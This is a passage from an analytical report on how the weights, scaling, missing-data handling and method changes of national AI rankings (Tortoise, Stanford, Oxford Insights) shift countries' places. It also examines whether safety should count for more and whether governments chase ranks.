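The proportional method has little effect because government strategy has a weight of only 0.04. No pillar can give up more weight than it has, and all the discounts must stay in the same proportion to the correlations, so this small weight limits every discount. Each discount is about a thirtieth of the correlation. Research and commercial ventures, for example, correlate at 0.86 but have a discount of only 0.029, so the method barely corrects for the overlap it was meant to address.

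The discount rule mainly affects government strategy. Discounts remove that pillar's entire weight, which is restored only through the pairs in which it has the higher score. Government strategy therefore counts for 8 per cent of the total if it is a country's best pillar and nothing if it is the worst.

A more basic objection to discounting is that a correlation between two pillars does not show that they measure the same thing. They can also correlate because one leads to the other or because large economies do well on both. Research and commercial success are different achievements, and a country with both may be stronger than a country with one. Campello and colleagues argue that research should have received less weight because it correlates so highly with other pillars, but this is convincing only if the overlap is redundant.

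### How far to trust the study

Campello and colleagues compared whole rankings using the Kendall distance, the share of all pairs of countries that two rankings put in opposite order. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones. The distance between Tortoise's ranking and the one with proportional discounts was 0.21, so about 400 of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 countries changed order.

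Only two of the reversed pairs are in the top ten, which contains the same ten countries in both rankings. All the other reversals must therefore be among the remaining 52 countries, where about 30 per cent of the 1,326 pairs would have changed order. Some of this is plausible, since the lower countries may have very similar totals and the method changes how much government strategy counts for them, but 30 per cent is still a lot for discounts this small.

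The simulated rankings raise further doubt. Under fully random weights, a typical simulated ranking differed from the consensus on about 10 per cent of pairs of countries, but Tortoise's differed on about 30 per cent. Tortoise's weights are no further from equal than a typical random set, so its ranking should have been about as close to the consensus as the simulated ones. When the simulations kept the weights in Tortoise's order, its ranking still differed from the consensus on 26 per cent of pairs, although the simulated weights were, on average, almost the same as Tortoise's.

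Something besides the weights probably adds to these distances. The published ranking may use slightly different data from the pillar scores the researchers had, or the comparison of the full lists may contain a mistake. Campello and colleagues provide their code, so others can check. Until someone does, the top-ten results deserve more confidence than the distances for the whole list. The paper's text has at least one mistake, as it puts Switzerland seventh in Tortoise's ranking while the tables put it ninth.

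The researchers also conclude that their consensus rankings are more robust than Tortoise's because they are closer to the simulated rankings. That closeness follows from how they made the rankings. If Germany beats Canada in 70 per cent of runs, a ranking that puts Germany above Canada disagrees with 30 per cent of the runs on that pair, while the reverse order disagrees with 70 per cent. A majority ranking uses the more common order for every pair, so unless there are cycles, no other ranking can be closer, on average, to the simulations it came from.

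The consensus ranking is therefore a good summary of how countries rank under many different weights. But its closeness to the simulations is not evidence that it describes countries' AI capacity better than Tortoise's ranking does. The consensus also depends on a choice of weights, though a less visible one, because drawing weights at random treats all seven pillars as equally important on average. Campello and colleagues recognise this drawback and suggest keeping an agreed order of importance, which brings back expert judgement.

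The acceptability figures are more useful than the consensus. In an earlier analysis of the 2022 edition, the same team found that the United States came first in 94 per cent of runs with random weights. The United Kingdom was third in Tortoise's ranking that year but finished third in under 7 per cent of the runs. No country finished third consistently. Israel did so most often, in only 24 per cent of the runs. A published ranking could include figures like these beside each position.

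### Weights and places in other editions

Tortoise changed its weights between its 2022 and 2023 editions. In 2022, talent, research and commercial ventures each had 21 per cent. In 2023, research had 26 per cent, commercial ventures 24 per cent and talent 15 per cent. Singapore rose from sixth to third, and the United Kingdom slipped from third to fourth. The new weights may have contributed, but the data changed too. Singapore's sixth place in 2022 was already doubtful, since it finished fourth in 76 per cent of the runs that kept Tortoise's order of importance.

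SecurityInformed (2024) reports that the 2024 edition expanded from 62 to 83 countries and added new indicators. Tortoise's mix of absolute and relative measures also works much like a weight, because it determines how much a country gains from being large.

Saudi Arabia rose from 31st to 14th in that edition. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024), the Tortoise analyst Joe White attributes the rise mainly to the government's announcement that it would invest $40 billion in AI, which it had not yet spent. Yet Saudi Arabia was already first for government strategy in 2023, when the pillar had only 4 per cent of the weight, so it had little to gain there. The pledge may have lowered other countries' scores on that pillar or counted towards another pillar, or Tortoise may have raised the weight of government strategy.

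The United Arab Emirates' results in the same edition are also hard to interpret. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024) reports that it rose from 34th to 12th for research and from 39th to 9th for development. Those two pillars made up 40 per cent of the total weight in 2023, but the country gained only eight places overall.

The United States, China, Singapore and the United Kingdom are the first four in the 2025 edition, in the same order as in 2023. The order below them has changed again. South Korea is fifth, France sixth, Germany ninth and Switzerland 12th, according to Comland. None of these reports gives the weights for 2024 or 2025, so it is unclear whether research and commercial activity still make up half of the score. Campello and colleagues' exact results apply only to the 2023 weights and that edition's 62 countries.

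## How much does the order depend on scaling, population, missing data and changes of method?

Before applying weights, the builder of an index puts the scores on a common scale, sometimes divides them by population, and estimates some missing values. Each of these steps can change a country's rank as much as a change of weights can, and readers have fewer ways to check them. For example, the sliders that Fattorini and colleagues built into Stanford's tool let readers change the weights but not the scaling or the treatment of missing data.

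### One outlier can flatten a whole scale

Min-max scaling scores every country relative to the leader, so if one country is far ahead, the others all end up near the bottom. In 2023, the United States led private AI investment with $67.22 billion. China came second with $7.76 billion, which gives it only about 11.5 points out of 100, and the other 34 countries in Stanford's sample all score lower.

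The United States' large lead on private investment shrinks that indicator's effect on the rest of the table. Private investment has 3.6 per cent of Stanford's total weight, so the United States gets 3.6 points from it and China 0.4. All other countries therefore differ by at most 0.4 points on it. Sentiment about AI on social media has a weight of 2.2 per cent, but countries can spread over much more of that indicator's range. In the contest for third place overall, sentiment can therefore make up to five times as much difference as private investment.

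A logarithmic scale spreads the lower countries out, because each doubling of investment adds the same number of points. The logarithm of zero does not exist, so the builder has to choose a floor:

score = 100 × log(country's value ÷ floor) ÷ log(highest value ÷ floor)

With a floor of $0.05 billion, China scores 70 instead of 11.5. The score also depends on the floor, and would be 56 at $0.5 billion and 77 at $0.005 billion.

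Switching to logarithms would add about 2.1 points to China's total, which was 30 points below the US total. A country with $1 billion of investment would gain about 1.5 points, more than the average gap between neighbouring countries ranked third to tenth. Many counts of papers, models and computing power are probably distributed in a similar way, so the gains could add up. Raw dollars suit an index of the amount of activity, while logarithms suit an index that treats a rise from $1 billion to $2 billion as equal to a rise from $30 billion to $60 billion.

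Two other methods are rank scaling and z-scores, which are distances from the average in standard deviations. The table applies all four methods to the real figures for the United States and China and to three invented countries.

| Country | Private AI investment ($ billion) | Min-max | Z-score | Rank scale | Logarithmic, floor 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 67.22 | 100 | 1.99 | 100 | 100 |
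| China | 7.76 | 11.5 | −0.31 | 75 | 70 |
| P | 3 | 4.4 | −0.50 | 50 | 57 |
| Q | 1 | 1.4 | −0.57 | 25 | 42 |
| R | 0.05 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 0 |

Z-scores leave the middle as crowded as min-max scaling does, since both methods only shift and stretch the original figures. But z-scores reward outliers more. In a sample of 36 countries, a country far ahead of 35 similar ones has a z-score of nearly 5.9, while the leader on an evenly spread indicator has about 1.7. Min-max scaling gives both leaders 100. Switching an index from min-max scaling to z-scores would therefore make the large American lead in investment count for more relative to a lead in, say, internet speed.

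Rank scaling removes the outlier problem but discards the size of the gaps between countries. With 36 countries, each place is worth 2.9 points, whether the gap is $59 billion, as between the United States and China, or a few million dollars between two small countries. This spreads out the scores in the middle of the table even where the countries hardly differ.

These choices matter most where countries' totals are close. In Stanford's ranking for 2023, the United Kingdom was third with 27.21 points and Singapore was tenth with 18.15, a gap of about 9 points. In the 2025 edition, the gap from third to tenth is only 6 points. Fattorini and colleagues advise readers to treat ranks outside the top few more flexibly. They report that France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea often swapped places between 2017 and 2023. An unusual figure in a single year can also change a country's rank,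 so the team plans to offer averages over three or five years.

They also suggest that modest investments could move a country a long way up the innovation sub-index because the scores are crowded. Fourth-placed Japan has 16.96 points and tenth-placed Spain 11.18, while China has 53.08. They are probably right, but if so, a different scale could also lift a country several places, and a rise of that size is weak evidence that the country has improved.

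### Totals and per-head figures

Dividing by population changes the order even at the top of Stanford's list. Per head, Luxembourg ranks first for 2023 with 46.84 points, Singapore second with 43.72 and the United States third with 27.29. The United States scores 70.06 on the absolute measure. Finland, Ireland, Israel, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Sweden also do well per head. Fattorini and colleagues name neither China nor India among the per-head leaders.

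Scaling by population lowers the American score because small countries score highest on many per-person measures, not because China catches up. In 2023, American private investment was about 9 times China's in total dollars and about 36 times China's per person (about $200 against $5.50).

Totals are better for judging a rival's military or commercial power, because a large country can concentrate its resources on a few projects. Per-head figures give a better idea of how much AI activity an ordinary worker or student is likely to encounter.

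Some indicators, such as the number of AI laws, make little sense per head, because a law covers everyone in a country. If Stanford's tool divides this number by population, one law in Luxembourg, which has fewer than 700,000 people, counts as much as about 500 in the United States. The United States passed 23 AI-related laws between 2017 and 2023. Fattorini and colleagues attribute Luxembourg's first place partly to policy and governance, so counting laws per head may have helped it. One large deal or productive laboratory can also sharply change a small country's per-head figures.

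Tortoise mixes totals with intensity measures, which adjust for a country's size. Stanford's two sets of scores show how far such a mix can lift small countries, although Tortoise's formula is different. In 2023, Singapore scored 18.15 in Stanford's absolute view and 43.72 per head. The United Kingdom scored 27.21 in the absolute view and at most 27.29 per head, since it ranked below the United States there. If the two scores are combined, Singapore passes the United Kingdom once the per-head score makes up about 36 per cent of the mix, or possibly less, but passes the United States only at 76 per cent. A moderate share of intensity measures is therefore enough to explain why Singapore can rank third at Tortoise and tenth at Stanford while the United States leads both.

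### Filling gaps with typical values

Because Stanford fills gaps with medians, the score of a country with many gaps partly reflects the typical country in the sample. In 2023 Stanford had data on 98 per cent of its indicators for the United States, but only 60 per cent for Turkey, 57 per cent for Saudi Arabia and 55 per cent for Russia. The team normally requires an average of 70 per cent over three years. It made exceptions for Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Estonia, Malaysia and Mexico because of their strategic importance, and it asks readers to interpret their results with caution.

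Russia's 55 per cent coverage means that 19 of its 42 indicators were missing. One of these, semiconductor exports, had no 2023 data for any country, so the method dropped it. Three other indicators in the index have a weight of zero. At least 15 of the 38 indicators that counted towards Russia's score were therefore filled in with medians, as were at least 14 of Saudi Arabia's.

Replacing missing scores with medians can change a country's total substantially. The five LinkedIn indicators are together worth 10.5 points, and about a third of the countries have no data for them. If the medians were 40 on the 0 to 100 scale, a country whose true scores would average 10 would gain 3.1 points, and one whose true scores would average 70 would lose as much. That is more than the gap between seventh and tenth place in 2023.

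Japan may be among the countries that lost points because medians were used in place of missing data. It had data for 71 per cent of the indicators, the lowest share in the top ten, and finished ninth, 0.3 points ahead of Singapore. At least eight of the values counted in its score were medians. Japan has so much research and industry that it would probably beat the median on some of those indicators, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

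Some of the missing values may actually be zeros. Stanford takes its supercomputer figures from the Top500, a list of the world's 500 fastest machines, and a country not on the list probably has no machine in that class. Yet Stanford's data cover only 75 per cent of countries on this indicator, which suggests that it treats unlisted countries as missing data, not as zeros. The same seems to apply to foundation models, for which coverage rose from 6 per cent of countries in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2023 as more countries began to produce them.

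If a country with no foundation models gets the median of those that have some, it could lose points by releasing its first. The loss would probably be small, because the leading producer has so many models that the median is near the bottom of the scale. Some of the gaps are also missing data rather than zeros, since Fattorini and colleagues say that their mostly English-language sources under-represent some countries.

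Coverage also changes from year to year. Between 2022 and 2023 it fell from 74 to 57 per cent for Saudi Arabia and from 79 to 55 per cent for Russia, so medians replaced real figures on several indicators for each. Either country could have moved in the ranking for that reason alone. When the semiconductor indicator was dropped, its weight was spread over the other infrastructure indicators. This raised the value of internet speed from 3.7 points to about 5.1, almost as much as the whole responsible AI pillar. The United Arab Emirates, which ranked fifth that year, had very fast internet.

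For its 2024 edition, Oxford Insights used a finer method, filling most gaps with the average of countries in the same region and income group, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*, a web page about that edition. This is a better guess for a typical country, but it hides whatever makes a country different from its peers. For 11 countries, including the United States and Canada, some gaps had no usable peer average and stayed empty.

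The publisher also left out countries with data for less than half of the indicators, but the score of a country just above that cutoff still relies heavily on estimates. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) acknowledges this for the Pacific countries it had newly added.

North Korea's results show how fragile such scores are. Oxford Insights gave the country a low score in 2023 and attributed it partly to missing data. It left North Korea out in 2024, then ranked it 167th in 2025. Iida and colleagues give North Korea 33.77 points for development and diffusion of AI, more than they give Argentina or Uruguay. Their report does not explain how they filled gaps in the data, but direct evidence alone seems unlikely to support that result.

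### New methods and sudden rises

Oxford Insights went from 40 indicators in three pillars to 69 in six for its 2025 edition. The report does not print the new weights, but anyone can recover them from the published scores. The AI infrastructure pillar and the development and diffusion pillar have 25 per cent each, governance and public sector adoption 15 per cent each, and policy capacity and resilience 10 per cent each. These weights reproduce the totals for the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, India, Brazil, Chile and Kazakhstan to within a hundredth of a point. Governance and resilience together make up a quarter of the total, compared with a third under equal weights. Public sector adoption and the development and diffusion pillar together make up 40 per cent.

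Many countries changed places in the year of the redesign. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reported that Egypt rose 14 places. Usmanova (2025), in *Kazakhstan advances in Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, reported that Kazakhstan rose 16, and Cruz, in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, reported that the Philippines rose seven. All three used the December 2025 scores, before the correction.

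| Country | 2024 edition | 2025 edition, December version | 2025 edition, corrected | Change from 2024 to corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 65 | 51 | 52 | up 13 |
| Kazakhstan | 76 | 60 | 58 | up 18 |
| Philippines | 56 | 49 | 43 | up 13 |
| Cambodia | 145 | 118 | 118 | up 27 |
| China | 23 | 6 | 8 | up 15 |
| Spain | 31 | – | 13 | up 18 |
| Jamaica | 122 | – | 99 | up 23 |
| Iraq | 107 | – | 128 | down 21 |

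The 2024 figures for Cambodia come from AKP's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (2026), and those for Iraq come from Shafaq News' *Iraq's AI readiness* (2025).

The correction alone moved the Philippines six places, almost as many as the seven it had reportedly gained in a year. The Philippines' governance score rose from 70.84 to 83.34, which explains most of the difference. Vietnam moved from 57th to 45th without changing any policy. The corrected report still says the Philippines rose seven places.

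Iraq's fall is the clearest sign that the two editions measure different things. Its score was 40.91 in 2024, and its corrected pillar scores for 2025 total 29.4. A government is unlikely to lose more than a quarter of its readiness in a year without some upheaval. In 2024, data and infrastructure counted for a third of the total score, and Iraq scored 54.25 there. In 2025, it scored 33.36 for AI infrastructure and only 5.28 for public sector adoption, a new pillar.

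The redesign also brought back the seven countries that Oxford Insights had left out in 2024 for lack of data. All seven rank above Sierra Leone, which is 175th and would be 168th without them. Only one of the seven, Monaco, ranks above Iraq, so their return explains only one of the 21 places that Iraq lost.

China ranks eighth but would be 12th if the six pillars had equal weights, so the new weights account for part of its rise. It scores only 49.02 for public sector adoption, well below its other pillars. Iida and colleagues say that outsiders have limited access to data on how China uses AI, and that complete data would probably place it higher. The countries from third to eighth are within 1.5 points of one another, so about ten more points for public sector adoption would put China third. It could reasonably be placed anywhere from third to 12th on this index.

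Some of the other rises reflect real events. Jamaica published its first AI strategy, Egypt published an updated one, and Kazakhstan opened a national supercomputer. But the 2025 report gives no scores for earlier years under the new method, so the effect of these improvements can't be separated from the effect of the new formula. The report still compares China's eighth place with its 23rd in 2024, and Spain's 13th with its 31st, as if the two editions were comparable. The same problem affects rankings within a region. The Tashkent Times reported that Uzbekistan led Central Asia under the 2024 method, while Kazakhstan now leads Uzbekistan by 0.6 points.

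Stanford cut its indicators from 42 to 23, which raised the average indicator's share of the total from 2.4 to 4.3 per cent, so each outlier or missing value can matter more. But Stanford seems to have handled its change of method better than Oxford Insights did.

Daily Excelsior reports that the new edition ranks the United Kingdom sixth and India seventh for 2023. The 2024 edition ranked them third and fourth for that year, so Stanford must have recalculated 2023, probably with the new indicators and perhaps also with revised data. India's rise from seventh to third therefore probably compares the two years by the same method, which would make it better evidence of a real change than Egypt's or Kazakhstan's. The effect of the redesign appears in the three places that the United Kingdom and India each lost for 2023.

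Recalculation does not make Stanford's whole series comparable. In the 2024 edition, 16 of the 42 indicators had no data for any country in 2017. The responsible AI pillar begins in 2019 and the public opinion pillar in 2020. Fattorini and colleagues report that the United States overtook China in 2018, but that year's ranking uses six pillars, while rankings from 2020 onward use eight. They warn that such gaps can affect comparisons over time. The American lead is now so large that this hardly matters for first place, but a country in the middle of the ranking, where scores are close, can seem to progress or decline because a pillar was added.

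## What happens to the order when safety counts for more?

Raising the safety weight can make two countries change places only if one leads on capacity and the other on safety. Simple algebra gives the weight at which they switch, so there is no need to simulate random weights.

### The switching point

Suppose a builder combines a capacity score and a safety score, and gives safety a share s of the total weight:

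new score = (1 − s) × capacity score + s × safety score

Country A has the higher capacity score and country B the higher safety score. B ranks above A when its lead on safety, multiplied by s, is larger than A's lead on capacity, multiplied by 1 − s. Solving for s gives the switching point:

s > A's capacity lead ÷ (A's capacity lead + B's safety lead)

In the invented example from the opening section, A scored 90 on capacity and 30 on safety, and B scored 60 and 70. A leads by 30 points on capacity and B by 40 on safety, so B passes A once safety has more than 30 ÷ (30 + 40), or about 43 per cent, of the weight.

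The third country, C, scored 70 and 55. B passes C at a safety weight of 40 per cent, and C passes A at 44.4 per cent. The order is A, C, B below 40 per cent and B, C, A above 44.4 per cent, so raising the safety weight from 39 to 45 per cent would reverse the ranking.

A country that leads on both scores stays ahead at every weight. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) applies a similar idea to rankings in general, calling a comparison between two countries robust if no set of weights within a chosen range reverses it. With a single safety weight, the comparison is robust if the weight at which the two countries swap places falls outside the range that a reasonable person might choose.

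### Recalculating the Oxford Insights ranking

The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index is a good test case because Oxford Insights publishes all six pillar scores for every government. Its resilience pillar, which covers society's adjustment to AI and new risks to national security, is the closest the index has to a safety score, but it is only a partial proxy for safety capacity.

The weights that reproduce the published totals assign 10 per cent to resilience. They also fit the withdrawn December 2025 edition, giving the totals that Cruz reported for the Philippines (57.76) and that the bank Credit Libanais reported for Lebanon (34.38).

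The table uses the corrected January 2026 scores for eight governments. The capacity score is the average of the other five pillars, weighted in their published proportions. It still includes governance, which has some safety content. Brackets show each government's place among all 195. Oxford Insights published the ranks for the 10 per cent weight, and the results at other weights are new calculations from its pillar scores.

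| Government | Capacity score | Resilience score | Resilience at 10% (published weight) | Resilience at one third | Resilience at one half | Geometric mean, resilience at one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89.5 | 78.3 | 88.4 (1) | 85.8 (1) | 83.9 (2) | 85.6 (1) |
| France | 79.9 | 88.6 | 80.8 (2) | 82.8 (2) | 84.3 (1) | 82.7 (2) |
| Netherlands | 78.4 | 66.6 | 77.2 (4) | 74.4 (13) | 72.5 (14) | 74.2 (13) |
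| China | 76.1 | 77.3 | 76.3 (8) | 76.5 (7) | 76.7 (8) | 76.5 (7) |
| Denmark | 73.1 | 90.0 | 74.7 (11) | 78.7 (4) | 81.5 (3) | 78.3 (5) |
| United Arab Emirates | 72.8 | 43.2 | 69.9 (19) | 62.9 (35) | 58.0 (47) | 61.2 (37) |
| Philippines | 60.8 | 58.2 | 60.5 (43) | 59.9 (42) | 59.5 (42) | 59.9 (42) |
| Egypt | 58.9 | 61.1 | 59.1 (52) | 59.6 (43) | 60.0 (40) | 59.6 (43) |

The United States stays first until resilience has 48 per cent of the weight, when France passes it. Few index builders would weight resilience that heavily, so the American lead is robust. Denmark passes the Netherlands at a weight of only 18 per cent, because it is 5.3 points behind on capacity but 23.4 points ahead on resilience.

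China's score hardly changes, because its resilience score is close to its capacity score. Its rank moves between seventh and eighth only because other countries move above or below it. The United Arab Emirates falls the most, by 16 places when resilience has a third of the weight and by 28 when it has half.

Outside cases like these, the larger weight changes the order only slightly. The top 33 governments in the published list all stay in the top 35 when resilience has a third of the weight. In the top ten, Denmark and Spain replace the Netherlands and Norway. Most of the movement is among governments that were already close together.

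The weight at which two countries swap places depends heavily on the data, as the Philippines and Egypt show. In the December edition, the Philippines was 49th with 57.76 points and Egypt was 51st with about 57.5. Egypt scored higher on resilience, with 62.81 according to Middle East AI News, against 56.62 for the Philippines. Raising the weight of resilience from 10 to just over 13 per cent would have put Egypt ahead.

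The January correction raised the Philippines' capacity score more than Egypt's and halved Egypt's lead on resilience. The switching point rose to 39 per cent. The comparison had been extremely sensitive to the safety weight and became fairly stable, although nothing had changed in either country. China fell from sixth in December, with 75.55 points, to eighth after the correction, a larger move than the change in weights produces.

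### What the resilience pillar leaves out

Denmark's rise to third place comes from its resilience score, which may be a poor measure of safety capacity. Oxford Insights gives Denmark 90.01 for resilience, the highest score in the world, but the *Global Index for AI Safety* gives it 19.1 out of 100 and ranks it 37th of 40 countries. The safety index lists no safety institution for Denmark and records no Danish participation in the ten international activities it tracks.

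The two measures rank the leading countries differently. Among the first 14 governments in the Oxford Insights ranking, the rank correlation between resilience and the safety index is −0.05, so a government's place on one doesn't help predict its place on the other. Timing explains some of this. Spain scores 81.70 for resilience and 24.3 on the safety index, but Zeng's team published the index in February 2025, and Iida and colleagues report that Spain launched a national AI safety regulator later that year.

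Differences in what the indexes measure probably explain more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how well countries have prepared for risks from the most advanced models. Its six main indicators include technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, accountability, and risk monitoring with early warning and response. The monitoring indicator overlaps with what Oxford Insights describes under resilience. Technical evaluation and verification do not obviously fall under resilience, although safety institutes seem to count. Iida and colleagues attribute the Pacific region's relatively good resilience score to Australia and New Zealand, which have safety institutes and belong to the international network of such institutes.

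Replacing resilience with the *Global Index for AI Safety* changes the ranking far more than raising resilience's weight did. When the safety index counts for a third of the score and the same five pillars make up the rest, the United States ranks first, the United Kingdom second, China third and France sixth among the 40 countries covered. Denmark ranks 19th, compared with fourth when resilience counted for a third.

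Part of this difference comes from scaling. The first 14 governments have resilience scores between 67 and 90, but their safety index scores range from 19 to 76, so the same nominal weight has more effect when applied to the safety index. Even so, anyone building a ranking in which safety counts for more has to choose a safety score before choosing its weight.

### A geometric mean

The geometric mean limits how far a high score on one pillar can make up for a low score on another, but it would not work over all six pillars because more than a dozen governments score zero for policy capacity. The last column of the table therefore combines only the capacity and resilience scores, with a third of the weight on resilience.

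The results barely differ from those of the weighted average with the same weights. Denmark drops from fourth to fifth, behind South Korea, because its two scores are 17 points apart. The United Arab Emirates loses another 1.8 points and two places. The other six governments in the table keep their places.

This agrees with *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review that compared 17 ways of combining scores for ten invented countries. Thirteen of the 16 alternatives to the arithmetic mean produced rankings that correlated with its ranking at 0.88 to 0.99, and the countries that moved mostly had unbalanced scores. The invented data had strong trade-offs between indicators, so real data, where good scores tend to go together, would usually produce even smaller changes.

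Replacing an arithmetic mean with a geometric mean lowers a country's score most when it does very badly on one pillar. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of conscious AI, gives the Netherlands 70 for adaptive capacity and 8 for institutional engagement. The arithmetic mean of those two scores is 39 and the geometric mean is 23.7. Few leading governments have gaps this wide in the Oxford Insights data, so a geometric mean would do little to penalise weak safety in that ranking.

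### A minimum safety score

A stricter rule would bar any country with a safety score below some minimum from the top places, however strong it is elsewhere. The effect on the Oxford Insights ranking depends almost entirely on the minimum chosen. For example, the rule could keep the published weights but admit only governments with a high enough resilience score to the top 20.

| Minimum resilience score | Governments in the published top 20 that fail | Result |
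|---|---|---|
| 50 | United Arab Emirates | They fall from 19th to 21st |
| 60 | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia falls from 15th to 21st |
| 70 | Netherlands, Canada, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Ireland, Finland, United Arab Emirates | Only 19 governments in the world qualify |

With a minimum resilience score of 60, Ireland passes with 60.25 and Saudi Arabia fails with 57.39, a gap smaller than the likely error in either score. With a minimum of 70, the Netherlands drops from fourth place to 20th, and Kenya, 68th in the published ranking, rises to 19th because its resilience score is 70.74. Few readers would accept that Kenya's government is better placed to harness AI than the Dutch one.

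American hospital ratings limit how well a hospital with poor safety can score. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, gives hospitals one to five stars. Safety of care has 22 per cent of the weight, but until 2026 a hospital with a safety score in the worst quarter could still get five stars. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) describes the new rule, which limits such hospitals to four stars. It affected only 15 of the 3,203 hospitals rated.

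In 2027 the agency will replace the four-star limit with a tougher rule that takes one star from almost every hospital in the worst quarter for safety. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports the agency's estimates, based on 2024 data, that the limit would have affected 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the one-star reduction 459, or 16 per cent. The limit mainly stops hospitals with poor safety scores from getting five stars, while the reduction gives many more hospitals a reason to improve.

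Applying the hospital rule to the Oxford Insights ranking would not affect any of the top 70 governments. The worst quarter of governments for resilience score below about 30, and none of the top 70 scores that low. To affect the leading countries, a minimum for national rankings would have to be an absolute standard or a comparison among those countries only.

CMS also applies its rule only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, so that a single unreliable figure cannot lower a hospital's rating by a star. The same precaution would be difficult to apply to countries, because one piece of evidence can determine much of a country's safety score, as Argentina's cybercrime unit probably did on the *Global Index for AI Safety*.

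### For and against a larger safety weight

The case for giving resilience a larger weight rests on incentives. At the published weights, a government that gains one point on AI infrastructure can lose 2.5 points on resilience without lowering its total. If resilience had a third of the total weight, one point gained on infrastructure would make up for only about half a point lost on resilience.

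The United Arab Emirates' case shows how much the weight on resilience could matter to a government that watches its rank. Raising its resilience score from 43 to 80 would move the country from 19th to 14th under the published weights. With a third of the weight on resilience, its current score would put it 35th, and the same improvement would move it to 12th.

But this argument depends on the score rising only when safety improves. If a government can gain the same points by publishing a plan or signing a declaration, a larger weight also increases the incentive to do those things.

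A larger safety weight also changes the order little if safety scores mostly follow wealth. Zeng's team found that developed countries are generally better prepared, and the 33 leading governments in the Oxford Insights ranking hardly move as a group when resilience counts for more. *Composite Indices*, a later article by Foster, McGillivray and Seth, links the number of robust comparisons in an index to how strongly its components move together. When countries that lead on one component usually lead on the others, few pairs have a switching point. An index's builder could then advertise a large safety weight and still publish nearly the same order.

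Measurement error is a more serious objection, because its effect on the total grows in proportion to the weight. An error of five points in a resilience score changes the total by half a point at the published weight and by 1.7 points at one third. Scores near the top are close enough for 1.7 points to move a country several places. With resilience at one third, five extra points would lift Germany from tenth place to seventh. The 71-point disagreement over Denmark is far too large to treat as ordinary error.

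The available scores disagree so much about which countries are safe that, for now, this objection outweighs the incentive argument for weights as high as a third or a half. A weight of 10 per cent may well be too low for a good measure of safety capacity, but raising it now would reward countries for whatever the chosen measure happens to count.

Even with better data, no weighting can solve the problem that countries share the risks of AI, because people all over the world use models that a few companies build. Denmark could have excellent institutions and still be exposed to a dangerous system developed in the United States or China. Zeng's team similarly writes that no country can solve the challenges of AI safety alone, however well it has done.

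A combined score also treats capacity and safety as interchangeable contributions to a country's own success. Suppose one country scores 90 on capacity and 50 on safety, and another scores 50 and 90. With equal weights, both get 70 from an arithmetic mean and 67.1 from a geometric mean. But the first country is more likely to build a system that could cause harm abroad, and has weaker safeguards against that harm.

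A minimum safety score separates these two countries, which is its main advantage over a larger weight. But if the minimum is the same for everyone, the country with the world's most advanced developers must meet the same standard as a country with none. The United States, with a resilience score of 78.28, would pass every minimum in the table above. That score measures how well American society and government have prepared for AI, and a high score does not reduce the danger from an American model that its developer has failed to control.

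## Do governments change policy to climb the rankings?

Governments pay attention to AI rankings, but there is much less evidence that they change policy because of them. Announcing a good rank is weak evidence of influence because it takes a ministry almost no effort. Adopting a rank as an official target is stronger evidence, because it gives officials a reason to pursue the rank for its own sake. Passing a law mainly to earn points is stronger still, and altering data to change a country's rank is the clearest sign that somebody valued the rank above what it measures.

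Government announcements and targets for AI rankings are easy to find, but there is little evidence that governments have changed policy to climb them, and there is no known case of altered data. Researchers know far more about the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which compared how easily firms could start and run a business under each country's rules. It led to thousands of reforms, some of doubtful value, and ended in a scandal over its data.

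### Announcements and rank targets

Spain's digital ministry cites the country's seventh place in Stanford's ranking as international recognition. Cambodia's state news agency reported the country's rise in the Oxford Insights index, and the press reported rises for Egypt and Kazakhstan, all in the year Oxford Insights changed its method. Such announcements suggest that officials expect a good rank to impress people, but they come after the rankings are published and mostly report good results. Governments can also choose which ranking to cite, so India can mention its third place in Stanford's ranking and ignore its 65th place in the IMF's.

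Several governments have gone further and put ranks into their AI strategies:

- Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy of 2020 aimed for the top 15 countries in AI by 2030.
- Vietnam's 2021 strategy aimed for the top 60 by 2025 and the top 50 by 2030.
- Turkey's strategy for 2021 to 2025 aimed for the top 20 in international AI indices.
- Uzbekistan's strategy of October 2024 aimed for the top 50 of the Government AI Readiness Index by 2030.

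Uzbekistan's target is the most specific because it names the index, while the others leave open which ranking counts. Saudi Arabia was 14th in Tortoise's 2024 edition and is 15th in the corrected Oxford Insights ranking for 2025, so it has already met its 2030 target on two indices. But it is not in Stanford's top ten, and its Tortoise rank seems to be largely due to an investment pledge.

A country can also reach a target without doing anything. The correction to the Oxford Insights index moved Vietnam from 57th to 45th, past its 2030 target on that index.

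A ranking target matters inside a government because somebody has to report on it, but it does not show which policies, if any, the government adopted to reach it.

### What researchers have found about AI rankings

Writers on AI indices often assume that rankings influence policy. Campello and colleagues write that global rankings shape national AI strategies "somehow", but they do not test this. The dates they give suggest that rankings did not start the trend of publishing national strategies. Canada and Finland published theirs in 2017, the year the Oxford Insights ranking first appeared, and Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed in 2018. Tortoise's index began only in 2019. Governments that published strategies later may have been responding to rankings, but they may equally have been copying their neighbours.

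In *Global indicators and AI policy* (2023), the political scientist Tero Erkkilä examined how seven indices frame AI policy. Four were established measures of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital whose publishers had started to present them as relevant to AI. The other three were made for AI: the Tortoise and Oxford Insights indices and a ranking of cities by the Oliver Wyman Forum, part of a consulting firm. He mapped where each index got its data, compared what the indicators measured, and read the accompanying reports for the policies they recommended.

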